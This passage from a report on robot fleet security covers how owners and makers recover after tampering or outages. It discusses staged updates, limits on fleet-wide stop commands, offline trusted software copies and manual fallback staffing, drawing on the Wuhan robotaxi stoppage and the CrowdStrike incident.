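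Remote help runs out quickly when many robots need it at once. If 1,000 robots each need one minute of help an hour, 17 people can keep up as long as the requests are spread out. If all the robots ask at the same moment, the last one waits almost an hour. Some of the stopped Waymo cars were also blocking each other, according to Stanford CIS, so staff may have to free stopped vehicles in a particular order.

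On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some in the middle of main roads. One passenger spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, and videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Police blamed a system failure. In September Baidu had still not published the cause, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026).

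Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers. If so, anyone who could cut that connection could have caused the same stoppage without touching a car. A draft Chinese standard would require self-driving systems to handle a lost connection safely on their own, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

### The order of work

After an attack, the maker's cloud service may be down or under the intruders' control. Each recovery step therefore needs someone who can do it without that service.

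| Step | Who must be able to do it | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bring the robots to a safe state | Anyone on site | Stop buttons, and one switch for the whole site |
| 2. Cut the update channel | The owner's network staff | A way to block updates without blocking the stop command |
| 3. Preserve evidence | Site staff | A separate recorder, and written instructions |
| 4. Revoke keys and accounts | The owner for its own accounts, the maker's root-key holders for signing keys | A way to load a new signed key list at the robot |
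| 5. Reinstall from a trusted copy | Technicians, or the owner of a home robot | Software stored offline, tools and spare parts |
| 6. Verify | The owner's own verifier, or an independent tester | A list of approved hashes stored offline |
| 7. Return to service in stages | The site's safety manager | Written conditions for each stage |

CISA advises plants to plan as if the control system were actively working against safe operation. For a robot, the first step in responding to tampering must therefore not depend on the policy or the fleet dashboard. Robots without a simple safe state need the backup controllers and distances described earlier.

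Cutting power can destroy evidence, as it did at Petro Rabigh, so staff should stop a robot's movement but leave its computers on, unless that would be dangerous. They do not need to preserve every robot. Viasat learned what it needed from a few modems, and setting aside 20 robots out of 10,000, including any that behaved strangely, would delay the recovery very little.

Reinstalling a robot's software before blocking the intruders' access lets them alter it again. Viasat's engineers were still dealing with attacks on the network many weeks after the modems failed. But cutting off the update channel also blocks the manufacturer's repairs, so technicians need another way to deliver files, such as a USB drive. The robot should check signatures on those files as strictly as on any others.

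The owner cannot replace the maker's signing keys without the maker. If the maker has gone out of business, the owner's only option may be the physical switch for adding a key.

### Choosing a trusted copy

SANS and E-ISAC recommend keeping a vaulted copy of control logic, safety logic and firmware. For a robot, the vault should also hold the model weights, settings and joint calibrations. Intruders may have been in the network for months, as they were in Ukraine, so the owner should keep every release with its date and hash, and restore one from before the intrusion began.

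If the robot's version counter blocks that copy, the maker first has to patch it and sign it as a new version. A maker that has never practised this will have to do it for the first time in an emergency.

Each robot can also carry a recovery copy of its software in memory that its main computer cannot change. A person with no technical training could then restore a home robot by holding down a button. The copy will probably be old and have known flaws, so the robot should stay offline and motionless until it has newer software.

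### What hands-on repair costs

If 10,000 robots each needed 30 minutes of hands-on repair, the work would take 5,000 hours. Fifty technicians working eight hours a day would need 12.5 working days to finish, and half an hour of travel per robot would double that.

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small part of the fleet and waits before sending it to more robots. If the maker had caught the same fault after updating 1% of the fleet, the technicians would have 100 robots to repair, which is one hour of work each.

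| Situation | Robots that need a technician | Working hours for each of 50 technicians |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet has the fault | 10,000 | 100 |
| The whole fleet has it, but 90% recover with a button | 1,000 | 10 |
| The maker catches it at 1% | 100 | 1 |

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without staging the release. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then 8.5 million devices had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages.

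The first stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. If a fault affects one robot in 1,000 each day, the chance that at least one of 100 robots shows it within *t* days is

1 − 0.999^(100*t*).

This chance is about 10% after one day, 50% after a week and 95% after 30 days. Once the update reached all 10,000 robots, the same fault would appear about ten times a day. A month is usually too long to wait, so the maker can use the first stage to catch obvious failures and a larger second stage to find rarer ones. With 1,000 robots, the chance reaches 95% in three days.

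Some faults appear only in unusual places. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their shared software could let them drive into closed construction zones, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). A small first group of robotaxis might not have encountered such a zone for weeks.

Staging does not catch an update that an intruder has written to behave normally until it reaches the whole fleet. It also fails if an intruder who controls the release server can skip the stages. To prevent skipping, robots outside the first group could require an extra signature, which the maker adds only after reviewing the first group's results.

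### When a patch is urgent

Delaying an update is risky if attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes. Suppose the maker of 10,000 robots updates 1% of them immediately, brings the total to 10% after one day and updates the rest two days later. Compared with updating every robot at once, this leaves robots unprotected for 27,900 robot-days. If attackers take over 0.1% of unprotected robots a day, they take over about 28 robots because of the delay.

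Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the patch disables every robot that installs it. An immediate release would disable 100 robots on average. A staged release would disable one on average if the first stage always revealed the fault. In this example, staging is better unless attackers take over more than about 0.35% of unprotected robots a day.

The figures are invented, and the two kinds of loss are not equal, because a hijacked robot may injure someone while a disabled one usually just stops. But the average of 100 includes a small chance of losing all 10,000 robots at once, which could leave a hospital or warehouse unable to work.

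While it waits, a maker can often reduce the risk by turning off the vulnerable feature, blocking a connection or telling owners to keep people away from the robots. A small patch that fixes only the flaw is also quicker to test than one that includes new features. If no such measure works and attacks are spreading quickly, the maker should shorten the stages to hours but keep the first one, because a patch that stops robots from starting would probably be noticed even within an hour.

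### A command that stops every robot

If a harmful update has reached the fleet, a remote stop command can contain it within seconds. But anyone who takes over the command can halt every robot, and in Wuhan the stoppage itself was dangerous. The designer can limit the command in several ways.

| Design | If a bad update is spreading | If an intruder takes over one operator's account |
|---|---|---|
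| One person can stop the whole fleet | Stops it in seconds | The intruder can stop every robot |
| Two people must approve | Takes minutes, or longer if nobody answers | The intruder can stop nothing |
| One person can stop 100 robots every ten minutes | Takes almost 17 hours for 10,000 robots | The intruder can stop about 300 robots in half an hour |
| Each site has its own switch | Depends on someone at every site | The intruder can stop nothing remotely |

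SANS and E-ISAC suggest similar limits for electricity companies. The control software could prompt the operator to confirm each action, and each workstation could control only part of the network. Little public evidence shows how well such limits work in robot fleets.

Combining these designs is better than using any one alone. One operator could stop up to 100 robots in ten minutes, and two together could stop the whole fleet. Two operators need to be reachable, even at night. If each operator answers within five minutes 90% of the time, independently of the others, a particular pair is available 81% of the time, but at least two out of five are available 99.95% of the time. The operators should not all depend on the company's own phones, because the intruders in Ukraine also cut power to telephone systems.

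The limits have to work even if an intruder controls the fleet server. A separate device could sign the stop commands and count them, and robots could require two signatures on any command that covers the whole fleet. A stop command should put a robot into its safe state, not simply cut the power. Restarting the fleet should always require two people, since an intruder could otherwise cancel a genuine stop.

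Intruders can also block a stop command by cutting the connection. If robots stop whenever they lose contact, an intruder can halt the fleet this way, but if they keep working indefinitely, nobody can stop them remotely. For most robots, a reasonable compromise is to finish or safely abandon the current task within a few minutes and then park. Local stop buttons must work throughout because they are the only stops that don't depend on a network, although they are no use if nobody is nearby.

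### When nobody can do the work by hand

Ukraine restored power quickly because the breakers still worked by hand and the power companies had engineers who knew how to use them. An owner who has replaced staff with robots may have neither advantage. For example, a warehouse may have shelves that people cannot safely reach, and the workers who knew the job may have left years ago.

Few owners will keep a full replacement workforce, since saving on staff is often why they bought the robots. A more affordable plan covers only the work that can't wait. Suppose a hospital's robots make 1,800 deliveries a day, and each would take a person 12 minutes. Making them all by hand would take 360 hours, or 45 eight-hour shifts. If only a tenth are urgent, five people a day are enough to cover those.

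Those people need training, access to the storerooms and a list of what to deliver that doesn't depend on the fleet server. The plan also has to work for months. Ukrainian crews worked by hand for more than two months. The robotaxis in Wuhan stayed off the road for four months and returned in August 2026 only in some outlying districts.

The owner should not assume that emergency services will move stopped robots. Waymo and San Francisco officials agreed that the company had relied too much on emergency services, according to SFCTA. An authorised person should be able to release the brakes of a robot in a public place and push or drive it aside without contacting the maker.

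### Recovering with the maker's cloud switched off

To test the plan, the owner should disconnect one site from the maker's cloud and tell staff that someone has altered the site's robots. The staff should stop every robot, set some aside as evidence, load a new key list and restore 20 robots from the offline copy. The owner's verifier should then confirm that all 20 run approved software. The owner can get a realistic estimate of full recovery time by multiplying the average repair time by the size of the fleet.

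The tester should also use one operator's account to try to stop more robots than the limit allows, then cut the connection and watch what the robots do. The people who can approve a full stop should receive an unannounced call at night. The maker should be able to show that a recent release paused after its first stage until somebody had reviewed the results. The site should do its urgent work for a full day without robots, using only the people and equipment named in the plan.
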